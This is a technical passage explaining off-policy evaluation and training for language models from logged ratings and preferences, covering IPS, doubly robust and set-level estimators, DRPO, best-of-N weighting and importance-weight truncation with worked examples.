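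Missing responses cause a more serious error. About 36% of logs of this size would contain no C. Suppose one of them has 17 records of A, with 10 approvals, and 3 records of B. The developer wants to evaluate a policy that gives A half the time and C the other half, which has a true value of 0.45. IPS gives 0.31, as if nobody would approve of C. Self-normalised IPS gives 0.59, as if users would like C as much as A. The developer should check both the effective sample size and the average weight, because the effective sample size of 17 doesn't reveal the problem, while the average weight is only 0.53 when it should be close to 1.

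In this case a larger log would include C and correct the estimate, but more data wouldn't help if the logging policy could never produce C. More generally, *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) notes that self-normalised IPS stays biased, however large the log, when the expected weight is no longer 1. Lefortier and colleagues warn that even with full overlap, the estimator can fail catastrophically when the average weight comes out far too low, as it did for their five-product banners.

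### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and adds a weighted average of the reward model's errors on the log:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\bigr).$$

If the reward model predicts 0.6 for everything, the direct method estimates the value of always giving C as 0.60. The single C record has an error of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the correction is 20 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.4 and the estimate is again 1.00. The estimates for the other policies also match IPS, because a constant prediction adds 0.6 and then subtracts 0.6 times the average weight, which here is 1.

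To see why only one part has to be right, let $\hat\pi_0$ be the propensity the developer recorded and $\pi_0$ the true one. Averaged over possible logs, the error of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\bigl(\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)\bigr)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The first factor is the reward model's error, and the second is zero when the recorded propensity is correct. If either factor is zero for every response, so is the product. Dudík and colleagues derived this result for policies that always choose the same action in a given situation. The version here also covers policies that choose at random.

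For example, suppose the developer recorded B's propensity as 0.30 instead of 0.15, and the reward model predicts 0.6 for B instead of 0.7. For a policy that always gives B, IPS would average 0.35, because every weight is half what it should be. The direct method would give 0.60. The doubly robust estimator would average 0.65. Its error of −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 is smaller in size than the error of either other method.

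When the reward model and the recorded propensities are both wrong, though, the doubly robust estimator can be less accurate than the reward model alone. This happens when the recorded propensity is less than half the true one, which makes the second factor less than −1. In the last section, a 1% error at every token grew to a factor of seven over 200 tokens. If the recorded propensities were too low by that factor, the doubly robust estimator's error would be six times as large as the reward model's.

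The developer also has to fit the reward model on different records from those used in the correction. A model that had memorised C's one approval would predict 1.0 for it, so the correction for C would be zero. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, suggest splitting the log and fitting the reward model on one part. To use all the data, the developer can then swap the two parts and average the results.

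A good reward model reduces the variance because the weights then multiply its errors instead of the full ratings. However, individual ratings are still random. Even if the reward model predicted exactly 0.3 for C, the typical error in the estimated value of always giving C would fall only from 0.54 to 0.46, because each user's rating is 0 or 1 and its difference from 0.3 still gets a weight of 20.

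Dudík and colleagues compared the estimators on nine classification datasets with 4 to 26 labels each. They created logs by picking one label at random for each item and revealing only whether it was correct. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator had the smaller overall error. The direct method, which used a linear reward model, was much more biased. These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the propensities exactly and no weight could exceed 26.

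### Estimates for language models

Xiang and colleagues tested the estimators on human preferences from two public collections of model responses, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They used ratings of some models' responses to estimate how often a different target would beat a pool of opponents. A group of language models, each with under 15 billion parameters, acted as the reward model. One target was a mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses and human-written ones. The average error was about 0.26 for both IPS and the direct method, and 0.13 for the doubly robust estimator.

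The importance weights probably contributed little to this improvement. When Xiang et al. corrected the reward model by its unweighted average error on the log, the error was 0.11. They also had to estimate the weights with a classifier that distinguished the two sources of responses, because they lacked the models' probabilities. Their own method gives more weight to logged responses that are close in meaning to the target's. It reduced the error to 0.07, although its results varied more between runs. For GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, replacing the learned text representation with word counts cut the doubly robust error from 0.088 to 0.023, so the choice of representation can matter as much as the choice of estimator.

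To calculate exact weights, the developer needs the probability each model assigns to a response that the model may not have generated. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer this for their chat models, and that Fireworks AI was the only reliable host its researchers found for open-weight models. A developer who runs both models can calculate the probabilities directly. The doubly robust estimator also needs one new response and one score per prompt for every target policy, so the total grows as the policy changes throughout training.

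Evaluating a few decisions instead of the text also keeps the weights manageable. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* considers only which tool the coach used, if any, and whether it answered concisely or in detail. This leaves eight combinations, and at most 0.29% of the weights reached the study's limit of 50. To estimate satisfaction, the researchers used a doubly robust estimator and divided each correction by the estimated probability that the user would rate that turn. The division helps with missing ratings only if the recorded data explain who rates.

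With only seven students and 280 ratings, the advantage of heavy tool use was very uncertain. The 95% interval for its combined reward ran from 0.001 to 0.524 and overlapped the interval for never using a tool, which ran from −0.045 to 0.198. The method is also limited to policies that differ in their decisions about tool use, so it couldn't evaluate a model that makes the same decisions but writes better answers.

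### One rating for a whole conversation

If users rate a conversation only at the end, the importance weight has to cover every reply. The users' messages cancel out as long as a user would write the same thing after the same conversation under either policy. If the target policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to write each of five replies, the final rating has a weight of 32. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) divide the final rating into a share for each step. Each share needs only the weights up to that step, so the share for the first reply gets a weight of 2 instead of 32. A neural network estimates the shares, which have to add up to the final rating after any discounting of later steps. Training also encourages the network to give similar shares to similar actions in similar situations.

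Gao and colleagues tested this on brain stimulation for four people with Parkinson's disease and on a tutoring system, where improvement between two exams replaced the rating. They used logs from 1,148 students to evaluate four tutoring policies, then checked the policies on another 140 students. Dividing the outcome into shares reduced the average error from 0.77 to 0.57 for importance weighting and from 1.03 to 0.86 for the doubly robust estimator, but it didn't clearly help identify the best policy. Neither system was a chat assistant, and a sum of shares may poorly describe a conversation that one bad answer ruined.

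For language-model agents, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a simulator on the log and running the target policy inside it, which avoids the need for weights. The estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy, much as the direct method depends on the reward model.

### Which estimator to use

The developer can first check the effective sample size and the average weight, which need no reward model. If the effective sample size is large and the average weight is close to 1, the logged ratings can correct a reward model or replace it. If the effective sample size is close to 1, the developer has few options besides relying on a reward model or moving the target policy closer to the logging policy.

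| Estimator | What it needs | When it fails | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | A reward model and new responses from the target policy | The reward model is wrong about the target policy's responses | The log has no usable propensities, or the effective sample size is tiny |
| IPS | Correct propensities and overlap | A few heavy weights dominate the estimate | There are few possible responses, or the two policies are similar, and the log is large |
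| Self-normalised IPS | Correct propensities, overlap and an average weight near 1 | The log lacks responses that the target policy often gives | There is no good reward model, and the average weight varies moderately around 1 |
| Doubly robust | Propensities, overlap, new responses and a reward model fitted on separate records | Both the reward model and the propensities are wrong, or most weights are near zero | The reward model is reasonable, the propensities are reliable and the effective sample size is adequate |

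## Estimating value from comparisons and rankings

The estimators in the last section need a rating for each logged response. Many logs instead record comparisons, in which a person saw two or more responses to the same prompt and said which was better. If people preferred answer A to answer B in 80 of 100 comparisons, both answers could be excellent or both could be useless. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, point out that absolute quality scores can't be recovered from such data, so anyone who uses them must first define a score that comparisons can estimate. The usual choice is some form of win rate, which depends heavily on the opponents the policy faces.

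### The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

In the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF usually assumes, the difference between two responses' scores $s$ sets the chance that one beats the other:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x,y)-s(x,y'))}}.$$

A response that scores 1 point higher than its opponent wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time. Adding 10 to every score does not change these predictions.

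The model can't represent cyclic preferences. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, two-thirds prefer the detailed answer to a funny one, and two-thirds prefer the funny answer to the brief one. The best-fitting scores are then equal, so the model predicts a 50% split for every pair. Xu and colleagues think real preferences probably violate the model in this and other ways. People may also favour whichever response they see first, so Frauen and colleagues add a term for position to the score difference.

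The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of $K$ responses. It assumes that a person picks a favourite with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, removes it, picks the next from those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{s(x,y_j)}}.$$

If three responses have $e^{s}$ equal to 6, 3 and 1, the first is the favourite 60% of the time. The second then beats the third 75% of the time, so this ranking has a probability of 45%. With two responses, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

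Near-duplicates are a problem for Plackett–Luce. If people are evenly split between a brief answer and a detailed one, adding a second brief answer almost identical to the first should leave the detailed one with about half the votes, but Plackett–Luce predicts it will get a third. This matters for language models, which often give several versions of the same answer.

Rankings seem to contain useful information that pairs leave out. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B identified the top response 50.1% of the time when trained with Plackett–Luce, compared with 45.2% when trained with Bradley–Terry. In one test with noisy rankings, the gap was wider, at 43.8% versus 31.9%.

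### Value as agreement with people's first choice

Bhargava and colleagues define value for a policy that produces a list of responses. They start with a limited set of candidates for each prompt, such as the model's most frequent answers, and rescale the model's probabilities for these candidates to sum to 1. The policy draws $K$ different candidates one at a time, choosing among those that remain in proportion to their probabilities. A person then ranks the list by preference. The value is the probability that the person ranks the policy's first draw highest.

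If the target policy had produced the log, the developer could estimate its value by counting how often the first response was the favourite. When a different policy produced the log, the simplest correction is IPS with an importance weight for the whole list. Write $A_i$ for the list in record $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if its first response was the favourite and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{list}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(A_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(A_i \mid x_i)}\,m_i,
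\qquad
\pi(A \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)}{1-\sum_{j<k}\pi(y_j \mid x)}.$$

The weights can be extreme because there are so many possible rankings. Seven responses can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and two policies may give the same ranking very different probabilities.

### Weighting sets instead of lists

Under Plackett–Luce, a person's favourite depends on which responses are in the list, but not on their order. Suppose a person saw A and B and preferred B. List-level IPS uses this preference only if the logging policy drew B first. Bhargava and colleagues instead use every record, and score the target policy by its probability of putting the favourite first.

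Let $S_i$ be the unordered set of responses in record $i$, $y_i^*$ the favourite, and $\nu(S \mid x)$ the probability that the target policy draws the set $S$ in any order. The corresponding probability for the logging policy is $\nu_0$. The set-level estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{set}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\nu(S_i \mid x_i)}{\nu_0(S_i \mid x_i)}\,\pi(y_i^* \mid S_i,x_i),
\qquad
\pi(y \mid S,x)=\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in S}\pi(y' \mid x)}.$$

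For example, suppose A and B are the only candidates and people always see both. The logging policy draws A first 90% of the time, the target policy draws B first 90% of the time, and 60% of people prefer B. The target's value is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. List-level IPS weights records where B came first by 9 and the rest by 1/9. The set-level weight is always 1, because both policies always produce the same set. In the set-level estimator, each record contributes 0.9 if the person preferred B and 0.1 if they preferred A. Both estimators average 0.58, but with 100 records the typical error is 0.21 for the list-level estimator and 0.04 for the set-level one. The list-level estimator would need nearly 30 times as many records to be as precise.

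Researchers on recommendation systems use a similar method. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) describes estimators that assume a user's reaction to one item in a list depends only on certain other items. These estimators use a weight for just those items instead of one for the whole ranking. Both methods rely on an assumption about people's behaviour to lower the variance. If people tend to choose whatever they see first, the set-level estimator is biased, so it helps to show the responses in random order.

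The formula is also inexact when people see only some of the candidates. Suppose the target policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and draws two. Among the lists that contain A and B, A comes first 58% of the time, but the formula for $\pi(y \mid S,x)$ gives 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Bhargava and colleagues' proof for the estimator treats these two figures as equal, which is correct if the list contains every candidate but not here. A developer can remove the bias by using the exact figure, which is the total probability of all the orders that start with the favourite, divided by the probability of the set.

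For the doubly robust version, Bhargava et al. fit Plackett–Luce scores to the logged rankings and use them as the reward model. The direct-method part averages the predicted chance that the first response in the target policy's list is the favourite:

$$\hat V_{\text{set-DR}}(\pi) = \hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\nu(S_i \mid x_i)}{\nu_0(S_i \mid x_i)}\bigl(\pi(y_i^* \mid S_i,x_i)-\hat q(x_i,S_i)\bigr).$$

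Here $\hat q(x,S)$ is the reward model's prediction of how often the target policy's first response would be the favourite, given that the policy drew the set $S$.

### Tests of the estimators

Bhargava and colleagues first tested the estimators on synthetic problems with seven candidate responses, where they knew the true scores. They averaged results over 50 runs, by default with two responses per list and 3,000 records per log. When the reward model had the right form, the set-level doubly robust estimator was the most accurate and the list-level one was second. When they added noise to the reward model's inputs, the direct method became less accurate than the IPS estimators, while the doubly robust estimators were less affected. The set-level doubly robust estimator was also consistently among the best at ranking policies correctly, which matters more than accuracy if the developer only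 wants to pick one.

The test with language models used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset in which GPT-4, rather than people, ranked seven responses from various models to each prompt. The logging policy was Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and the target policies were mixtures of Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3, ranging from pure Phi-3 to pure Llama 3. For lists of more than two responses, set-level IPS was the most accurate, followed by the two doubly robust estimators, which had almost identical results, and then list-level IPS. For pairs, the direct method did well. Most prompts had two top responses of similar quality, so a constant prediction of 0.5 was nearly right and importance weights only added noise.

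This was easier than evaluating a language model on a real log. Phi-3 hadn't written the logged responses. The researchers calculated the probability that each model would assign to the seven existing responses and treated those responses as the only possible ones. When a list contains all seven, every set-level weight is exactly 1, so the estimator doesn't have to correct for a difference between the policies.

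### Training on the estimates

To train a policy, Bhargava and colleagues maximise

$$\hat V(\pi_\theta)-\gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr),
\qquad
\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $\hat V$ can be any of the estimators. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the logging policy. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the logging policy seldom gave. The number $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty.

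The experiments used three synthetic problems, each with seven possible responses and 1,000 logged records. In the first, people compared pairs of responses that the logging policy had chosen uniformly at random. The second used pairs from a logging policy that was already good, and the third used lists of four from a uniform policy. DPO was among the best methods on all three problems, and the set-level doubly robust estimator came second. The direct method sometimes did better than RLHF.

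This is weak evidence about how well the method would train a language model. The researchers ran each optimisation once, so some of the differences between methods could be chance, and they chose settings that made training stable. The test also provides little evidence about the penalty. With seven responses and a uniform logging policy, the KL divergence can't exceed log 7, or about 1.95. They set $\gamma$ to 0.001, so the penalty could lower the estimated value, which ranges from 0 to 1, by at most 0.002. Even under these favourable conditions, training on an off-policy estimate didn't clearly beat DPO, which needs no importance weights.

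### A policy can score well by having bad alternatives

More basically, this definition of value can favour the worse policy, as an example that is not in the paper but follows from its definition shows. Suppose the lists have two responses, and one policy gives a mediocre answer with probability 0.9 and an awful one with probability 0.1. People almost always prefer the mediocre answer, so the policy's first response is the favourite about 90% of the time and the policy's value is about 0.9. Another policy gives two excellent answers with equal probability. People like them equally, so that policy's value is 0.5.

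Users would much rather have the second policy. If 40% of users approved of the mediocre answer, none approved of the awful one and 95% approved of each excellent one, the first policy's average rating would be 0.36 and the second's 0.95. A perfect estimator of the paper's value would still rank the first policy higher, so better propensities or a larger log wouldn't help.

Training on this value could even teach the second policy to give awful answers. Suppose it moves 10% of its probability from the two excellent answers to an awful one. It now draws the awful answer first 10% of the time and loses those comparisons. But it also draws an excellent answer followed by the awful one 16% of the time, and it wins almost all of those comparisons instead of half. Its value rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

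This happens because each policy generates the responses that its first response is compared with. A list that contains every candidate avoids the problem, because the first response is then always compared with the same candidates. Such a list isn't possible with open-ended text, where the definition fails in another way. If a language model draws two long responses independently, each is equally likely to be the better one, so the first beats the second half the time, however good the model is.

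Set-level weighting also stops helping when responses are long. When every response has a tiny probability, both orders of a pair are about equally likely, and the weight of the set is roughly the product of the two responses' weights. In the last section's example of 200-token responses, 100,000 ratings had an effective sample size of about 39. Reaching the same effective sample size with pairs of such responses would take about 250 million comparisons.

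### Win rate against a fixed policy

Xu and colleagues avoid these problems by defining a policy's value as its win rate against a fixed reference policy, which is the probability that a person prefers the target policy's response to one from the reference policy. Their method, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), estimates this win rate. The reference policy is also the logging policy, so the log contains pairs of responses drawn independently from it, along with a person's choice between the two responses in each pair.

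In the example above, suppose the reference policy gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time, the better answer always wins, and equally good answers each win half the time. The policy that mixes mediocre and awful answers then has a win rate of 0.35, and the one with two excellent answers has a win rate of 0.75.

The estimator again combines a model's predictions with a weighted correction. Record $i$ has responses $y_i$ and $y_i'$ with importance weights $w_i$ and $w_i'$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the person preferred $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. The preference model $\hat g(x,y,y')$ predicts the chance that $y$ beats $y'$. The estimated win rate is

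$$\begin{aligned}
\hat p(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl\{&\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[\hat g(x_i,y,y_i)+\hat g(x_i,y,y_i')\bigr]\\
&+\tfrac12\,(w_i-w_i')\bigl(z_i-\hat g(x_i,y_i,y_i')\bigr)\Bigr\}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is a direct method. For each prompt, the developer samples new responses from the target policy, and the preference model predicts how often they would beat each of the two logged responses. The second line corrects the preference model using the person's choice. Suppose the model gave $y_i$ a 60% chance of winning and the person chose it, so the prediction was 0.4 too low. If the target policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write $y_i$ and half as likely to write $y_i'$, the correction is ½ × (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.3.

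Each weight covers a single response, because the opponent comes from the reference policy and needs no reweighting. The weights are therefore much less extreme than the set-level weights for pairs, although each is still a product over all the tokens of a long response. The preference model doesn't have to follow Bradley–Terry, so it can represent cyclic preferences. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, groups DRPO with other methods that work directly with preference probabilities.

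A win rate measures how often a policy beats the reference, but not by how much. A policy that is slightly better than the reference on 60% of prompts and dangerously wrong on the other 40% has a win rate of 60%.

### The two safeguards in DRPO

Like the doubly robust estimator for ratings, the win-rate estimate needs only the preference model or the reference policy's probabilities to be right, not both. If a developer doesn't know which model wrote the logged responses, Xu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model to imitate those responses and using its probabilities.

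They also prove a result about the trained policy. Let $\varepsilon_g$ be the typical error of the preference model and $\varepsilon_0$ the typical relative error of the reference probabilities. The gap between the trained policy's win rate and the best one available is at most of the order of

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}+\frac{v}{n}+\varepsilon_0\,\varepsilon_g,$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the KL penalty and $v$ measures how flexible the class of policies is. More data shrinks the middle terms but not the last one, which is a product of the two errors. If both errors are 0.1, the product is 0.01. When Bradley–Terry holds, the corresponding bound for RLHF contains the full error of the reward model, and the bound for DPO contains the full error of the reference probabilities.

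These are upper bounds on the gap, so a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a better policy. The proofs also assume that no importance weight exceeds some constant, and the bounds get looser as that constant grows. If two models differ by a factor of up to 1.2 at each token, a 200-token response could have a weight of about 7 quadrillion. Xu et al. limited every weight to between 0.04 and 2.5 during training, a step the theorem doesn't cover. With that limit, the correction can't fully offset a bad preference model when the policies differ a lot.

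### Experiments with DRPO

The first experiment tested the estimator on film reviews from IMDb. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 25,000 reviews, gave it the first five words of a review, and had it write two continuations. A sentiment classifier, used in place of human judges, picked the more positive one. They then trained a target policy with DPO and estimated its win rate over the fine-tuned model. With a base model of 125 million parameters, the true win rate was 68.1%.

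They replaced the correct preference model with random numbers, the correct reference policy with the model before fine-tuning, or both. The table gives the typical errors for Qwen2.5-7B, a larger base model, calculated as the square roots of their mean squared errors.

| What is correct | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Reference policy only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
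| Preference model only | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

One correct model is clearly better than none. However, when only the reference policy is correct, the error hardly falls after 1,000 comparisons, although in theory it should approach zero. This may be because the researchers capped the weights at 100 in this test, which leaves a bias that more data can't remove. An error of 13 percentage points would make it hard to tell a good policy from a mediocre one, so in this test the estimator needed a good preference model as well as correct propensities.

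For training, they used two standard preference datasets. The first was TL;DR, which consists of Reddit posts and summaries, with Pythia 1B as the starting model. GPT-4o mini judged the results and was told to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear and kept the main idea. DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat standard DPO and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. It also beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. IPO targets the same win rate as DRPO but relies on the reference policy being right, which it wasn't on TL;DR because the reference model was trained on a filtered part of the data.

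The second dataset was Anthropic's collection of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B. DRPO with Bradley–Terry won 57% of comparisons against PPO but only about half against DPO. With a more general preference model, which doesn't assume a single score for each response, DRPO beat both. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DRPO was about as good as the DPO variants designed for noisy labels and better than the others.

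Off-policy training did better here than in the synthetic test, and these results come from actual language models, though small ones. The judges were language models too, so the experiments don't show that people would prefer the trained policies. The researchers tuned PPO but mostly left DPO and its variants at default settings, which may have made DRPO look better. None of the nine competing methods was DRPO without its importance-weighted correction, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the correction and how much from sampling new responses and scoring them with a preference model.

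### Work in 2026

Later work reduces the dependence on response probabilities in several ways. Frauen and colleagues treat each language model as a single competitor and estimate its average win rate against the others. Their weights depend on the probability of collecting a human judgement for a given pair of models, which the researchers control, rather than on the probability of a long text. They can add an AI judge's predictions and still get valid confidence intervals. The method suits leaderboards, but it can rank a new policy only after that policy has been in some comparisons.

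*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) covers training on many comparisons labelled by AI when only a smaller set has human labels. A policy trained with DPO on the AI labels alone would learn the AI judge's biases. The paper uses the human labels to correct the DPO objective, much as a doubly robust estimator uses logged feedback to correct a reward model.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, replace response probabilities with ranks. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes $N$ responses and a scoring model picks the one to show. Their log contains one rated response per prompt from the original model. If a fraction $F$ of the model's responses would score lower than the logged one, and ties are negligible, the importance weight of the logged response is

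$$w = N F^{N-1}.$$

For example, with $N = 4$, a logged response that scores higher than 90% of the model's responses has a weight of 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.9, and one that scores higher than half of them has a weight of 0.5. The developer can estimate $F$ by sampling more responses and scoring them. This also works for models that don't reveal probabilities. No weight can exceed $N$, however long the response is.

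Schweisthal et al. tested a doubly robust estimator with these weights on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using three models with two to four billion parameters. The feedback was whether the final answer was correct, rather than a human preference. The estimator tracked the true accuracy closely. The direct method was biased, even when its scoring model ranked responses well. For $N = 256$, confidence intervals from importance weighting alone were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as those from the doubly robust estimator.

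Even these bounded weights greatly reduce the effective sample size when $N$ is large. The average squared weight is $N^2/(2N-1)$, which is 2.3 for $N = 4$ and 128 for $N = 256$. The 3,973 evaluation problems would therefore have an effective sample size of about 1,740 for $N = 4$ and 31 for $N = 256$. The formula also applies only to best-of-N policies. Once a developer changes the model's parameters, the importance weights again depend on the probabilities of whole responses.

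## Training a language model on the estimate

To train on an off-policy estimate, the developer needs its gradient, which is the direction to move the parameters in to raise the estimate fastest. In the IPS estimate, only the target policy's probabilities depend on the parameters $\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta \hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

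Training raises the log-probability of each logged response in proportion to its rating and its importance weight. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same gradient with every rating and weight equal to 1. If the target policy starts as a copy of the logging policy, all the weights are 1, and the first step is the same as fine-tuning on the responses with a thumbs-up. Each weight then changes in proportion to the target policy's probability of giving that response, so a response that becomes twice as likely counts twice as much.

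If a thumbs-down is coded as 0, a disliked answer adds nothing to the gradient and becomes less likely only because other answers become more likely. Coding it as −1 makes training lower the answer's probability directly. With overlap and correct propensities, coding the ratings as 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1 wouldn't change the gradient on average, but in a finite log it would make training raise the probability of every logged answer, including the disliked ones.

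Self-normalised IPS avoids this, because its gradient subtracts the current estimate from each rating:

$$\nabla_\theta \hat V_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(r_i-\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}}\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In a log with 64% approval, a thumbs-up initially counts as +0.36 and a thumbs-down as −0.64. The estimate depends on the whole log, so a developer who trains on small batches has to keep a running average of the estimate.

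### The doubly robust gradient

The gradient of the doubly robust estimate has a part for new responses and a part for logged ones:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta \hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl\{&\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\hat r(x_i,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x_i)\bigr]\\
&+ w_i\bigl(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\bigr)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\Bigr\}.
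\end{aligned}$$

For the first line, the target policy writes new responses and the reward model scores them, as in RLHF. The second line uses only the differences between the logged feedback and the reward model's predictions. When the reward model predicted 0.9 for an answer, the answer gets a push of 0.1 times its weight if the user liked it and −0.9 times its weight if the user disliked it.

Generating new responses throughout training is slow. Lin and colleagues instead generate a set of texts once from a fixed model, then weight each text by its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the fixed model. This takes less computation but adds a second set of importance weights to the calculation.

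### A training loop

1. Start the target policy as a copy of the logging policy and set aside part of the log for checking.
2. Load the logarithm of each response's propensity. For doubly robust training, also fit a reward model on separate records and store its prediction for each logged response.
3. Draw a batch of records, for example 64.
4. For each response, add up the target's log-probabilities for the tokens, subtract the log-propensity and exponentiate the result. This is the importance weight.
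5. Multiply the weight by the rating, or by the rating minus the prediction, and treat the product as a constant. Multiply it by the gradient of the response's log-probability.
6. For doubly robust training, also have the target write a new response to each prompt, score it with the reward model and add its gradient.
7. Subtract the gradient of any drift penalty and update the parameters.
8. Return to step 3. Every few hundred steps, calculate the estimate, the average weight and the effective sample size on the records set aside, and stop if the effective sample size becomes too small.

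The logarithms matter because a 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 50% has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small for the number format that most training software uses. If the developer doesn't treat the weight in step 5 as a constant, the software will differentiate it too and produce the wrong gradient.

### How the weight grows with length

Suppose the logging policy gave a token a probability of 40% and the target policy gives it 42%. The ratio is 1.05, and nobody would notice the difference in the model's writing. If the same ratio holds for every token of a 200-token response, the importance weight is

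$$1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}300.$$

A 20-token response would have a weight of only 2.65. If the target were instead 5% less likely to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight would be about 0.000035.

If one response in a batch of 64 has a weight of 17,300 and the rest have a weight of 1, that response has 99.6% of the total weight. If a user gave it a thumbs-up, training will mostly raise its probability, which increases its weight further. Raising the probability of each of its tokens by another 5% would increase the weight to about 300 million. Limiting the size of each update prevents a huge step, but one user's rating still determines the direction of the step almost entirely.

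Developers therefore change the weights in one of several ways. The table shows what happens to the weights of the two 200-token responses.

| Treatment | Target 5% more likely to choose each token | Target 5% less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 17,300 | 0.000035 |
| Separate weight for each token | 1.05 per token | 0.95 per token |
| Length-normalised weight | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Weight truncated at 10 | 10 | 0.000035 |
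| No weight | 1 | 1 |

Each of these changes makes training more stable, but the gradient is no longer that of an unbiased estimate.

**Per-token weights** multiply each token's gradient by that token's own ratio. In effect, this scores each token as if the old model had written the rest of the response. For example, an answer in German can address the user formally or informally. Suppose users approve of a two-sentence answer only if both sentences use the same form, and the old model chose the form of each sentence at random. If the target now makes the second sentence formal 60% of the time, it should also make the first sentence formal more often. Per-token weights don't encourage this, because in the log the second sentence is formal half the time, whatever the form of the first. Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens up to the current one corrects for the earlier text, but not for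 the text that follows. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) studies prefix ratios of this kind.

**Length normalisation** takes the geometric mean of the token ratios. The 20-token and 200-token responses above then both have a weight of 1.05, although their true weights differ by a factor of 6,500. The correction is therefore weakest for long responses, where the two policies differ most, and a response that the target policy would almost never generate still counts nearly as much as any other.

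**Truncation** replaces any weight above a limit with the limit. When ratings are 0 or 1, this makes the estimate too low on average, and it most reduces the contribution of responses the target has come to favour. If the developer truncates the weight before taking the gradient, a response above the limit has no gradient. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that PPO stops learning from old data for this reason, because most responses soon fall outside its permitted range.

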